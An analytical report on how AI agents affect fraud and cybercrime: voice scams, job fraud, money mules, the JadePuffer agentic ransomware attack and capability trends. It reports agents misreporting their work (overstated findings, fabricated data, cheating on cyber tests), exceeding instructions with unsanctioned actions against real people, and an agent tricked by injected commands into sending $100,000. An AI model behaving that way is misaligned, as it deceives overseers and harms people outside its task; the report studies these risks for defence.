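Impersonation by phone has a limit that text doesn't, because a machine has to understand speech and answer within a second or so. In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) connected a voice model to a web browser and tried five scams five times each. The agents had to talk to a victim, obtain login details and complete the theft on real websites. They succeeded in 9 of 25 attempts (36%), at an average cost of less than $0.75 each. A bank transfer took 26 actions and about three minutes, and worked once in five tries.

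In several of the scams, most failures came from mishearing details such as a password. The researchers played the victims and believed everything they were told, so the test measured the agents' ability to carry out a theft, not to persuade anyone.

In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues tested vishing, or phishing by phone, by having an AI caller phone 240 people playing employees who held a made-up company's secrets. Overall, 52% gave away sensitive information, including 77% of those who had received no warning about such calls and 33% of those who had received the strongest warning. Each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16. Real employees would probably be more careful, because disclosing the secrets did the participants no harm. The drop from 77% to 33% is the more useful result, because it suggests that warnings work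 against AI callers as they do against human ones.

Calls to people who weren't expecting them are rarer. IT Brew's *DEF CON's vishing competition shows off social engineering tricks* (2024) reports that two experienced human callers competed against an AI system at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference. *Unsuspecting Call Recipients Are Super Vulnerable to AI Vishing*, by the security training company KnowBe4, says that none of the people the bots called showed any hesitation. A handful of calls in a contest can't establish a success rate, but the recipients had no reason to play along.

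A caller's voice no longer reveals much about whether the caller is an AI. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 16 scam openings to 22 listeners, who correctly identified the speaker as human or AI only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They mostly took AI clips for human and human clips for AI. The study used only two AI voices and two human speakers, all reading scripts with the "ums" written in, so the result may partly reflect people sounding stiff when they read. The clips also lasted only 10 to 15 seconds, and the experiment did not include calls in which the victim interrupts, changes the subject or asks an awkward question, which are harder to fake.

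### Holding down a job under a false identity

Some frauds require a conversation that lasts as long as the victim keeps paying. Anthropic's August 2025 threat report describes North Korean operatives who took remote programming jobs at large American companies under false identities. They used Claude to invent professional backgrounds, pass coding tests and then do the work. According to Anthropic, people who couldn't write basic code or communicate professionally in English could now get and keep these jobs.

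In this case the model mainly replaced skill. North Korea used to train such workers for years, so its training capacity limited how many it could place, and Anthropic considers that limit gone. The report has better evidence that the operatives depend on AI than that they hold more jobs because of it, since Anthropic sees their requests to Claude but not how many jobs they would have held without it. Each worker still needs a false identity that passes a background check and an employer willing to hire someone it has never met.

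Depending on AI for every task also creates a new weakness. A romance scammer who loses access to a chatbot can go back to a script, but someone who relies on AI to pose as a programmer has to answer colleagues' questions the next morning without it, unless they can switch to another company's model by then.

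## Receiving the money and moving it out of reach

Once a fraudster has stolen a bank password or persuaded a victim to pay, the money still has to reach an account the fraudster controls and leave it before a bank freezes the account or reverses the payment. A transfer to the fraudster's own account would lead the police to its owner, so most operations need someone else's. This is why Leclerc and Morgenthaler repeatedly found money mules in online frauds.

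### Why a stolen password is worth so little

The best argument that money mules limit bank fraud comes from *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2012). It starts from Regulation E, an American rule that limits a customer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50 if the customer reports it promptly. The bank has to refund the rest.

Florêncio and Herley conclude that any transfer that needs only a password must be reversible. Most American banks promise to refund theft losses in full, including the first $50. If customers could easily send money in a way that nobody could trace or reverse, any customer could move their savings to a second account of their own, report a theft and collect the refund. Banks couldn't afford that. For irreversible payments, they want something the customer can't deny later, such as a signature and an identity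 document shown at a branch.

A password thief can therefore transfer the money but can't stop the transfer from being reversed. A mule solves this problem by accepting the reversible transfer and sending the money on through an irreversible one. In Florêncio and Herley's example, the thief sends $9,000 from the victim's account to a mule. The mule, who believes this is a work-from-home job, keeps $900 and forwards the rest.

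| | Before the bank discovers the fraud | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The mule ends up losing exactly what the thief gains. If the mule can't repay it, a bank bears the loss.

How much a gang can take then depends on its mules:

money out = new mule accounts × amount each passes on before the bank freezes it

The journalist Brian Krebs interviewed more than 150 mules and reported that most received a single transfer and that each was worth slightly less than $10,000 to the gang. A gang that recruits 20 mules a week would therefore get out less than $200,000 a week, however many passwords it holds. One network of infected computers was collecting bank passwords at a rate of about 303,000 a year, and Cisco estimated that there might be 10,000 stolen credentials for every one that the available mules could handle.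 At anything like that ratio, an agent that steals ten times as many bank passwords adds nothing to the gang's income.

Phishers seem to have chosen their targets accordingly. In an earlier paper, *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010), Florêncio and Herley report that 40% of phishing sites in 2007 imitated PayPal, while the four largest American financial firms together attracted less than 1% of attacks. One of the four, Fidelity, protected its accounts with only a username and password, but it mostly held savings that rarely moved, whereas PayPal was built for payments between strangers.

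Florêncio and Herley list five thefts from small organisations that total about $5 million. The banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of that.

### Where the argument is weaker

Florêncio and Herley also rely on prices. Sellers offered stolen credentials for 5% of the account balance or less, which suggests that emptying the account is the difficult part. But these were asking prices, and they acknowledge that nobody had published an observation of a completed sale. They had earlier explained low prices differently, arguing that so many sellers cheat that buyers won't pay much for anything. The reversed thefts are better evidence of a cash-out problem than the prices are.

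Transvasive's *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (2012), a blog post, accepts that emptying accounts is hard but objects that Florêncio and Herley's reasoning about who loses the money applies only to consumers. They concede this. Regulation E protects American consumers but not businesses, so a business bears whatever its bank can't recover. This changes who pays for a fraud against a company, but the thief still needs a mule to receive the transfer.

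A victim who pays willingly is a bigger exception. The mule in the example loses legal protection by authorising the payment in person, and a romance scam victim does much the same. A victim who buys gift cards and reads out the codes, or buys cryptocurrency and sends it, has done the mule's job. This may partly explain why attackers asked for gift cards in nearly half of the business email compromise attacks that Fortra counted in August. Agents have become good at persuasion, which can replace cash-out to some extent.

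### Mules turned out to be easier to find

Florêncio and Herley thought mule recruitment could hardly keep pace with password theft, since emptying the accounts from that one network would have taken about a third of a million mules a year. Recruitment has since reached that scale. According to 2024 slides from the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre, part of India's Home Ministry, 4,000 mule accounts were reported in the country each day, or almost 1.5 million a year. One person can hold several accounts, so the number of mules is smaller.

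The same slides put reported losses at 500 million rupees a day, an average of 125,000 rupees (very roughly $1,500) for each of the 4,000 accounts. This estimate is crude, because not every fraud uses a mule and not every mule gets reported. But if it is roughly right, Indian gangs use up accounts quickly and get little out of each.

Mule accounts get used up, and some recent research models them that way. *PixSim* (2026) simulates fraud on Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system. After a fraud report or a block, the simulated gang may lose the account and have to replace it from its reserve. Because this is an assumption about how gangs work, the simulation can't show how hard replacements are to find.

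Banks are also getting better at spotting mules. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a machine-learning system that, in live use, raised the yield of a bank's alerts from 61% under the old rules to 89%. Yield usually means the share of alerts that investigators confirm, so it doesn't measure how many mules the bank missed.

Mules are one example of a wider shortage of ways to collect money. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) reviews studies of the spam trade, which found that a handful of banks processed the vast majority of purchases from spam advertising. Spammers could replace a website far more easily than a bank willing to take their customers' payments. The paper generalises from this that the resources for starting an attack are cheap and easy to expand, while the channels for collecting the money are scarce, face identity checks and grow slowly. Most of this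 evidence predates AI agents, but agents have mainly increased the supply of the resources for starting attacks, which were already cheap.

### Cryptocurrency does part of the mule's work

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) explains that cryptocurrency attracts criminals because payments don't go through a bank. In general, nobody can freeze an account or undo a transfer, even immediately after it is made. The records are public, but they show addresses instead of names.

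This helps only with money that is already in cryptocurrency. Someone must first convert a bank balance into it, and a thief usually has to convert it back to pay for ordinary expenses such as rent. Many of the exchanges that do this must verify their customers' identities. Marino and Juels count these exchange points among the few places where authorities can still intervene. The companies that issue stablecoins, tokens that track the value of an ordinary currency, can also freeze them. Marino and Juels add that offenders can look for exchanges that enforce the rules badly, so these controls are imperfect.

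In the investment scams run from the Southeast Asian compounds, victims make the first conversion into cryptocurrency themselves, using their real names and genuine identity documents, so they pass the identity check legitimately. This is a great advantage over stealing a password, but it takes weeks of conversation with each victim.

Thieves who steal directly from cryptocurrency firms don't have to convert bank money first, but they still have large sums to convert after the theft. TRM Labs' *The Rise of AI-Enabled Crime* (2025) estimates that hackers linked to North Korea stole about $800 million in 2024, using skilled people and elaborate laundering networks. TRM Labs sells software for tracing such money, so it has an interest in the problem appearing large. It also reports that a unit it helps run supported the seizure of more than $130 million in the unit's first six months.

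### Finding people to take the risk

A mule's main role is to be exposed in the gang's place, since the mule's name is what the bank or the police find when they investigate. An agent can't take that role, but it could recruit somebody who will. Gangs have long recruited mules with stories about jobs as a "clearing agent" or an "account manager", and agents already handle that sort of conversation.

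Some agents can now also hire people openly through RentAHuman, a marketplace launched in February 2026 where agents post jobs and pay human workers. The site reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026). The paper compares it to services that sell human help with the puzzles websites use to block bots, except that these workers can act in the physical world. Offenders used to find accomplices through forums and personal contacts, which took time, and the paper argues that a marketplace removes much of that friction. But these workers signed up to run errands, such as one agent's request to bring its user a cold Pepsi at a club in Barcelona, and it is unknown how many would lend a stranger their bank account.

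Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, asks who would be guilty if an AI agent hired people to carry out parts of a crime. An old English case deals with people who don't know what they are doing. A man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she ate some and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder, although the wife had handed over the apple. Krook concludes that the liability of a "tasker", a worker hired by an agent, depends on what the tasker knew or chose not to know.

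Krook works through five scenarios, and four of them are imagined:

- An agent with the instruction "make me lots of money" hires people and builds a pyramid scheme that its user never wanted.
- Nobody can identify the person who instructed the agent.
- Several users instruct an agent together and nobody is in charge.
- Agents recruit further agents, which recruit people who each know only their own task.

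Krook calls the remaining scenario, in which a criminal deliberately uses an agent to plan and staff a bank robbery, "not merely hypothetical". Krook's evidence is a man who used ChatGPT while planning to set fire to a Tesla Cybertruck, and the espionage campaign by Chinese hackers that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. No agent hired anyone in either case, so the staffing part of the scenario is hypothetical too. Krook also cites real agents that exceeded their instructions, including one that began mining cryptocurrency during its training, but they didn't recruit people either.

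According to Krook, the party is clearly liable in only one of the 20 combinations of scenario and party. That makes the gap in the law look wider than it is, because in five of the 20 the party is the agent itself, which no court could convict.

For money mules, financial liability may matter more than criminal liability. A mule who honestly believed the job was legitimate may escape conviction but still owes the bank $8,100. Krook notes that when the user is unknown, the tasker is the only person the police can identify, and they have a strong incentive to hold the tasker responsible. Mules have always been in that position. An agent can make mules cheaper to recruit without making each one usable for longer.

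### Identity checks and trust

An offender who doesn't want to depend on mules can try to open accounts under false names. Florêncio and Herley considered this impractical at scale because American banks required documents and a visit to a branch, which usually had a camera. Many banks now check customers by video, and AI can generate faces.

A June 2026 advisory from India's Cyber Crime Coordination Centre, quoted by Madhyamam, lists video identity checks among the safeguards that deepfakes "may be exploited to bypass". OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used to Bypass Facial Authentication and Commit Financial Fraud* (2026) classes the warning as a hazard, meaning a credible threat with no reported harm. There are signs of actual use elsewhere. TRM Labs cites a November 2024 alert from FinCEN, the American financial crime agency, about a rise in banks' reports of suspected deepfakes. So AI probably supplies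 some false identities, but an account opened with one still lasts only until the first victim complains.

Criminals and mules have trouble trusting each other. A mule may keep a large sum or, if they suspect fraud, go to the police. Marino and Juels think that smart contracts, programs that hold cryptocurrency and pay out automatically once a condition is met, could let criminals deal with partners they don't trust. Neither side could back out, so neither would need a reputation on the kind of forum Lusthaus describes. But the program must be able to verify that the condition has been met, which is easy for a cryptocurrency payment and much harder for a promise to forward a bank transfer. Marino and Juels illustrate the danger with a hypothetical pyramid scheme run by an agent, but the contract would work just as well without an agent.

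Giving an agent control of the money creates a new problem, because the operator has to trust the agent with it. Marino and Juels describe an agent that tried to tip somebody $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000. Another, AIxbt, sent $100,000 to an attacker who had fed it commands. Nobody can reverse such payments, which protects a thief from the bank but also makes the agent's mistakes permanent. Agents may not handle bank payments reliably either, since the old voice agents that Fang and colleagues tested often failed at transfers.

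### Faster thefts in India

The clearest contribution of agents is speed. The best recent evidence comes from CERT-In, India's national cyber agency, which has issued a series of warnings since 9 October 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *Cert-In* (2026) lists lenders, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges among the targets. In The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026), CERT-In says agents in one campaign cut the time between the break-in and the final damage from days to a few hours.

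The attackers often struck on weekends and holidays, when fewer people were watching, according to IANS's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026). They also returned to firms that had not fully repaired their systems.

CERT-In's November warning on unauthorised payments describes a change of method, in which attackers altered business records or approvals so that the companies' own systems made the payments in the normal way, without an alert. *CERT-In warns of AI-driven cyberattacks targeting payment systems across sectors* (IANS, 2026) reports that the victims included technology companies that support government payments. *MHA's I4C warns banks, fintech firms of AI-powered cyberattacks and machine-speed fraud* (Ranjan, 2026) describes a joint advisory by CERT-In and the Cyber Crime Coordination Centre that mentions individual unauthorised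 transactions of several crore rupees (one crore is ten million).

CERT-In did not disclose how much money the attackers took in total, or which organisations paid it out. Its November warning lists only break-in tasks for the agents, such as looking for exposed systems and adapting attack programs after an error, and CERT-In found many of these in a separate investigation. Where an approval record was altered, either an agent or a person may have done it. The joint advisory describes criminals using agents to take money out through payment interfaces and erase the evidence, but Ranjan's account of it doesn't show which of those steps the agents carried out by themselves. The evidence that agents speed up access to the payment system is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make the transfers unaided.

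The steps after the first transfer have not changed. According to the joint advisory, the stolen money goes through mule accounts, and the criminals then quickly move or withdraw it. At the rough Indian figure of 125,000 rupees per account, one crore (10 million rupees) would use up 80 accounts. A theft that takes a few hours on a Sunday needs those accounts ready beforehand, so agents that speed up the break-in may increase the demand for mules.

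Criminals probably don't need AI agents to move money quickly after the first transfer. The simulator in *PixSim* uses a median of three minutes before stolen money first moves on, a figure taken from a Brazilian central bank case, and does not attribute that speed to AI. A person with a phone can move money that fast. Where payments are instant, the bank has to act within minutes or delay the payment before it goes through.

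In February 2025 the vendor TRM Labs forecast that AI would speed up money laundering and was "poised to automate these operations significantly", though it put laundering in its least advanced category, where AI use is mostly theoretical but could cause disruption within a year or two. Almost two years have passed, and the Indian advisories still describe mules. AI also hardly came up in the darknet discussions of laundering that Sundriyal and colleagues counted.

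### Which crimes the cash-out limits

Whether cash-out is now the tightest limit depends mostly on who makes the payment irreversible.

| Crime | Who makes the payment irreversible | Probable tightest limit |
|---|---|---|
| Emptying bank accounts with stolen passwords | Mules | Mule accounts |
| Unauthorised payments from a company's systems | Mules, many at once | Mule accounts that are ready in time |
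| Business email compromise by bank transfer | Mules | Mule accounts, if agents do the research and the replies |
| Scams paid in cryptocurrency or gift cards | The victim | Victims willing to pay |
| Ransom demands paid in cryptocurrency | The victim | Victims willing to pay |
| Theft from cryptocurrency firms | Nobody needs to | Converting large sums |

The case is strongest for the first two rows. Stolen passwords already outnumbered mules before agents made break-ins easier, and the Indian attackers still needed mule accounts at the end. The case is less certain for business email compromise, because many fraudsters ask for gift cards and nobody has shown that agents keep up the deception until a company pays. Romance and investment scams are more likely limited by the specialists who close the deal and the shrinking number of people who answer a stranger.

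Stolen cards don't fit the table well, because the thief can sell them and leave the cash-out to the buyer, who then faces the same bottleneck.

Price data could settle much of this. If agents have made mule accounts the bottleneck, gangs should be paying more for them and launderers should be taking a larger share. The 10% commission in Florêncio and Herley's example was low for something supposedly so scarce, although a mule who believes the job is legitimate doesn't know to ask for more. No public data series tracks either price from before agents to now, so the ranking in the table is a judgement based on how the crimes work.

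## How agents' errors limit criminal operations

An agent can break into a company within an hour and still earn its operator nothing, for example because it loses the key to the files it has encrypted. Mistakes like this are an accidental safeguard, unlike a model's refusals, which are deliberate. How much such mistakes protect people depends on which step the agent gets wrong and whether anybody notices in time. The best-documented example is an extortion attack from June 2026.

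### The JadePuffer attack

In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand money for the key. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what the cloud security company Sysdig considers the first such attack that a language model ran from start to finish. Sysdig named the operator JadePuffer.

The agent got in through a flaw in a server's software for building AI applications. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation*, but the server still ran the old version. The agent searched the server for passwords, AI access keys and cryptocurrency wallets, copied its database and looked for other machines within reach. Its real target was a separate server that held databases and a service storing the settings of other software. It logged in to the database there with an administrator's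 password, but Sysdig doesn't know how it got the password.

The agent then tried to create an administrator account for itself, but the login failed. Twelve seconds later it was testing two possible causes at once. Thirty-one seconds after the failure, it deleted the faulty account and sent a corrected version, and the next login worked. Clark argues that a person would need much longer to read the error, find the cause and write a fix.

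Next the agent encrypted all 1,342 items in the settings service, deleted the originals and their history, and left a note demanding Bitcoin. It then deleted whole databases. According to a comment in its code, the data had already been backed up to another server, but Clark found no evidence of this. In total the agent ran more than 600 separate pieces of code.

The extortion attempt was a failure. The agent's program displayed the encryption key once and never stored or sent it, so the victim couldn't recover the settings even by paying. The payment address appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's developer documentation, which language models see many times in training. But it is also a working address, with 737 transactions and about 46 bitcoin received, and its owner has immediately moved every deposit elsewhere.

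Clark suggests that the model may have reproduced the address from its training data, in which case the money would go to a stranger who collects whatever arrives. Alternatively, the operator may have supplied their own address, which happens to be the documentation's example. That would be a remarkable coincidence, but Clark can't rule it out without seeing the agent's instructions.

A wrong address stops the offender from collecting a first ransom. An offender who loses the key may still collect one, because the victim may pay without knowing that the key is gone.

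### Who was in charge

Clark's report describes a complete extortion operation driven by a model, but Clark told CyberScoop that a person "still set up and pointed the operation", provided its servers and chose the victim (*Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*). The administrator's password hadn't come from the victim's systems, which suggests that somebody obtained it in an earlier break-in.

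Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, who complains that many reports give the agent too much credit and overlook the operator. Walton considers the operator an amateur who let the agent encrypt a system without making sure anyone kept the key. WatchGuard's *Ransomware Tracker (Entry #356)*, by contrast, describes the agent as acting without human intervention, though it notes that most of what is known comes from Sysdig. The Decoder adds that neither the victim, the police nor another security company has confirmed Sysdig's account, and that Sysdig sells products for detecting such attacks.

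These accounts disagree less about the facts than the headlines do. In the crime script, a person chose the target and obtained the infrastructure, while the agent broke in, did the damage and wrote the demand. The remaining dispute is whether the criminal or the model was responsible for the mistakes. If Walton is right, a more careful criminal using the same model might have avoided them. If the model is to blame, other operators who use it face the same risk until it improves. Only someone who has seen the criminal's instructions to the agent could settle this.

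### Errors that announce themselves

The agent could repair the failed login because it received feedback that the login had failed. It received no such feedback when it lost the key. The program ran and the files were unreadable, so the step looked finished to the agent.

Visible errors produce an immediate signal, such as a rejected password, while silent errors produce one much later or not at all. In the JadePuffer attack, the agent made visible errors during the break-in and the destruction, and corrected them quickly. The silent errors were the lost key, the unverified backup and perhaps the payment address, all of which concern how the operator would have made the victim pay. This is probably because computers respond immediately to technical steps, while a ransom demand is tested only when a person tries to pay it and get the files back.

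The difference matters a great deal over a long operation. Suppose an operation has ten steps, the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and one failure ruins everything. If the failures are independent, the chance of completing all ten is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

If errors are independent, an agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time has about a 60% chance of completing a ten-step operation. At 99% per step, the chance is about 90%. If the 95% agent notices every failure and retries once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, and the chance of completing all ten steps rises to about 98%.

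| Agent | Chance of completing ten steps |
|---|---|
| Right 95% of the time, never retries | 60% |
| Right 99% of the time, never retries | 90% |
| Right 95% of the time, notices half its failures and retries once | 77% |
| Right 95% of the time, notices every failure and retries once | 98% |

An agent that notices its mistakes therefore does better than a more accurate one that doesn't. With nine visible steps and one silent one, the operation succeeds 93% of the time, and the silent step causes about 70% of the failures.

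This calculation assumes that a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested that kind of consistency on 544 questions that most people find easy. The Google team wrote the questions in groups of four close variants and asked 18 models each one six times. They then calculated how often a model would get all four variants right on four tries each, for 16 correct answers in total. The five best models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but met the stricter standard only 86% of the time.

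If errors were random, a model that is right 97% of the time would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 60% of the time. The measured 86% is higher because a model's errors tend to recur on the same questions. Averaged over all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and retrying can't help with those. In the ten-step example, if half of the failures would recur on every retry, an agent that notices every failure completes the operation 77% of the time, the same as an agent that overlooks half of its failures but fixes the rest by retrying.

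Kelly and colleagues' error rates don't transfer directly to break-ins, because they picked questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and the models had no tools. But most of the wrong answers in the study gave no sign of being wrong. The models declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of failed cases. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their failed cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%.

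Agents can also take a shortcut and report success. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its tests of models' cyber abilities. Evaluators read the records afterwards to catch this, and an operator who used an agent against dozens of companies would have to do the same.

### Spies who had to check the results

The clearest account of false reports during a real attack comes from espionage, not crime for profit. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign by Chinese state-sponsored hackers in which, by the company's estimate, agents did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The hackers, whom Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025, targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.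 Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

People chose the targets. The group's software then split each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to copies of Claude, which mapped the networks, tested weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data. Anthropic bases its estimate of the agents' share of the work partly on their speed. At the peak, they made thousands of requests, often several per second. Outside researchers questioned that estimate, according to Briefly's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous*.

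Even when the agents did 90% of the work, the operators still made the most important decisions. They approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, authorised the use of stolen passwords to go further into a network, and decided which data to take and keep.

| Job | Agent's time | Operator's time |
|---|---|---|
| Find a weakness and use it to get in | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes |
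| Copy a database and sort its contents | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes |

The agents' reports were unreliable. Anthropic says that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting publicly available information as critical discoveries. The operators therefore had to check every result carefully, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

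Somebody who tries a bad password finds the error at once, but public information passed off as a secret is harder to catch, because it is accurate and only a person who knows the subject can tell that it is worthless. A spy agency can employ such people, and it loses some time if one of them is fooled. It also doesn't need anybody to pay, so the campaign is little evidence of how agents would handle the steps at which JadePuffer failed.

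### Supervision brings back the time constraint

Human checks make an agent's work more reliable, but they use up time the agent was supposed to save. At the upper end of Anthropic's first example, the agent works for four hours and the operator for ten minutes, so one operator could keep up with 24 agents. If the operator finds that the reports can't be trusted and spends an hour checking each one, that number falls to four.

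Once an operator's time is fully taken up with checking agents' reports, faster agents don't help. If an agent did the same job in two hours instead of four, an operator who needs an hour to check each report could keep up with only two agents instead of four, and the number of checked results per day would stay the same. Heiding and colleagues' tailored phishing emails had a milder version of this problem, since each took about a minute to check.

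Supervising an agent also takes skill. Operators will have trouble judging whether an agent has properly done work they couldn't do themselves. The person behind the attacks on 600 firewalls, who couldn't compile code, could tell whether a firewall had opened but would have struggled to assess a report on the network behind it. An experienced intruder could quickly see that something was missing from the same report. This is one reason to expect agents to help skilled criminals more than beginners, as forum members found with programming.

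Criminals can choose not to check an agent's work. This makes sense when each attempt takes few resources and they lose little if it fails, as in the two card thefts, but much less sense when they have more to lose.

### Which steps can absorb mistakes

If an agent garbles 5% of 10,000 phishing emails, the fraudster still has 9,500 good ones. The same error rate does far more damage at the payment step. A romance scammer who has spent six weeks on a victim and then gives the wrong account details loses the payment and possibly the victim, and can't quickly replace either by sending more emails.

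The cost of an error generally rises along the crime script:

| Step | What one error usually costs the offender |
|---|---|
| Choose a target | One wasted message |
| Obtain tools and accounts | Some time, since a faulty program or a rejected account is usually obvious |
| Break in or win trust | One attempt, or more if it raises an alarm |
| Receive the money | Everything invested in that victim |
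| Move it out of reach | The proceeds, and possibly the offender's identity |

At every step, large-scale crime with agents tolerates errors that waste an attempt much better than errors that identify the offender. If one attempt in 1,000 leads the police to the operator, somebody who makes 20 attempts a year runs a 2% risk of exposure that year, while the risk after 1,000 attempts is 63%. The investigators who found the card thieves' open servers benefited from an error that exposed the offenders.

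An agent can also create risks by doing more than its operator asked. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In a criminal operation, similar behaviour would create victims nobody had chosen, and some of them might have better defences than the intended victims, or police forces more likely to investigate.

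### What a failed attack does to its victim

A clumsy scam message usually fails without harming its recipient, because the offender needs the recipient's cooperation to do any damage.

In attacks on data, an agent's mistakes can make the outcome worse for the victim. JadePuffer's victim lost its settings and several databases whether or not the operator was ever paid. A competent gang would have sold the victim the decryption key, but the agent's mistake removed that option. In the intrusions that Gambit Security investigated, mistakes also left a firewall unreachable and destroyed data.

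Such failures could still protect future victims if they put criminals off. But the deterrent is weak when attempts take almost no money or effort. Twenty companies may lose their databases in failed attacks that take the offender only an evening.

Established ransomware gangs have more reason to worry, because their business depends on victims believing that payment works. If a company's data is worth $200,000 to it and the gang demands $50,000, paying is worthwhile only if the chance of getting the data back is above 25%. A gang known for losing decryption keys would push its victims' estimate of that chance below 25%, and would make other gangs' victims less willing to pay too.

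In line with this reasoning, the security company ZeroFox predicted after the JadePuffer report that the next known ransomware attack of this kind would come from an unknown or low-reputation group, not one of the ten leading gangs. ZeroFox judged that agent-written code was still unreliable and likely to result in broken extortion demands. It had also not seen anyone selling ready-made kits for attacks by agents in the first half of 2026, which agrees with what Hughes and colleagues saw on the forums.

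### How quickly the errors are disappearing

The best measurements of agents' reliability over long cyber tasks come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It estimates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 16-minute tasks at that rate, so it would fail more often on tasks that take an expert an hour.

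In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which means almost tripling in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth in a year. METR, a research non-profit, tracks the same quantity for software work, and AISI calculates from METR's results that it has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. The next two models AISI tested, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above AISI's trend.

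These estimates became uncertain because the models grew too capable for the test. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. AISI also limits the computing each attempt may use, to keep results comparable over time. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the length of task they can complete.

An 80% success rate is also low for somebody who needs several such tasks to go right, since three in a row would succeed only 51% of the time. AISI's 32-step simulated attack is closer to a whole operation. One version of Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, and a newer version soon completed it in six of ten. The newer version also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

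If all 32 steps were equally difficult, three successes in ten attempts would mean the agent got about 96.3% of steps right, counting steps where it fixed its own mistakes, and six in ten would mean 98.4%. The failure rate per step would have fallen from 3.7% to 1.6% between two versions of one model. Ten attempts are too few to rule out luck, and an attempt can also fail because the agent runs out of its computing budget. But the calculation shows how a small gain at each step can double the number of completed attacks.

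Errors are a stronger safeguard against criminals who run freely available models to escape refusals and account bans, because those models are less reliable. The American standards agency NIST found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same 32 steps on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. This extra protection doesn't last long. In July 2026 AISI found that two leading freely available models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

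Consistency is improving too. On Kelly and colleagues' strict standard, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 83% and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92%. Anthropic's Claude Fable went from 50% to 74% between versions 5.1 and 5.2. The cheapest models are far behind. The two weakest scored 19% and 26%, even though they answered 69% and 75% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also cite research in which agents' consistency improved more slowly than their overall accuracy, so an agent is probably less dependable than its average score suggests.

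These tests provide more evidence about visible errors than silent ones. In a simulated network, the agent finds out almost immediately whether a password works or a machine responds. AISI's simulated attacks also end before anyone has to collect a payment. An agent could complete all 32 steps and still write a ransom demand that nobody could usefully pay. There is therefore the least evidence of improvement on the errors that cost JadePuffer's operator the most.

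Operators can also improve faster than models do. On 20 July 2026, less than three weeks after its first report, Sysdig announced that JadePuffer had returned to the server it had used in June. Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* reports that the attacker now had a purpose-built encryption program instead of improvised scripts. The program targeted trained AI models, which Sysdig estimates cost $75,000 to $500,000 each to rebuild. When the first attempt to deliver it failed, the attacker produced six new scripts in under five and a half minutes and arrived at one that worked.

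Sysdig identified the attacker by the ransom contact address, which was the same as in June. It found no sign that the program could copy data out and no website for publishing stolen files, so the only threat was still destruction. It is unknown whether anybody paid. The attacks were only weeks apart, too short a time for better models to explain the change, and the purpose-built program suggests that a person had put in some work.

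## Total losses and the steps where crime can still be stopped

Cheaper research, faster break-ins and automated conversations should eventually show up in crime statistics. Losses are rising in several countries, but they were rising before AI agents existed, and victims and police often can't tell whether an offender used AI.

### What Americans reported losing

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) adds up the losses in complaints to the agency's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

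| Year | Reported losses | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

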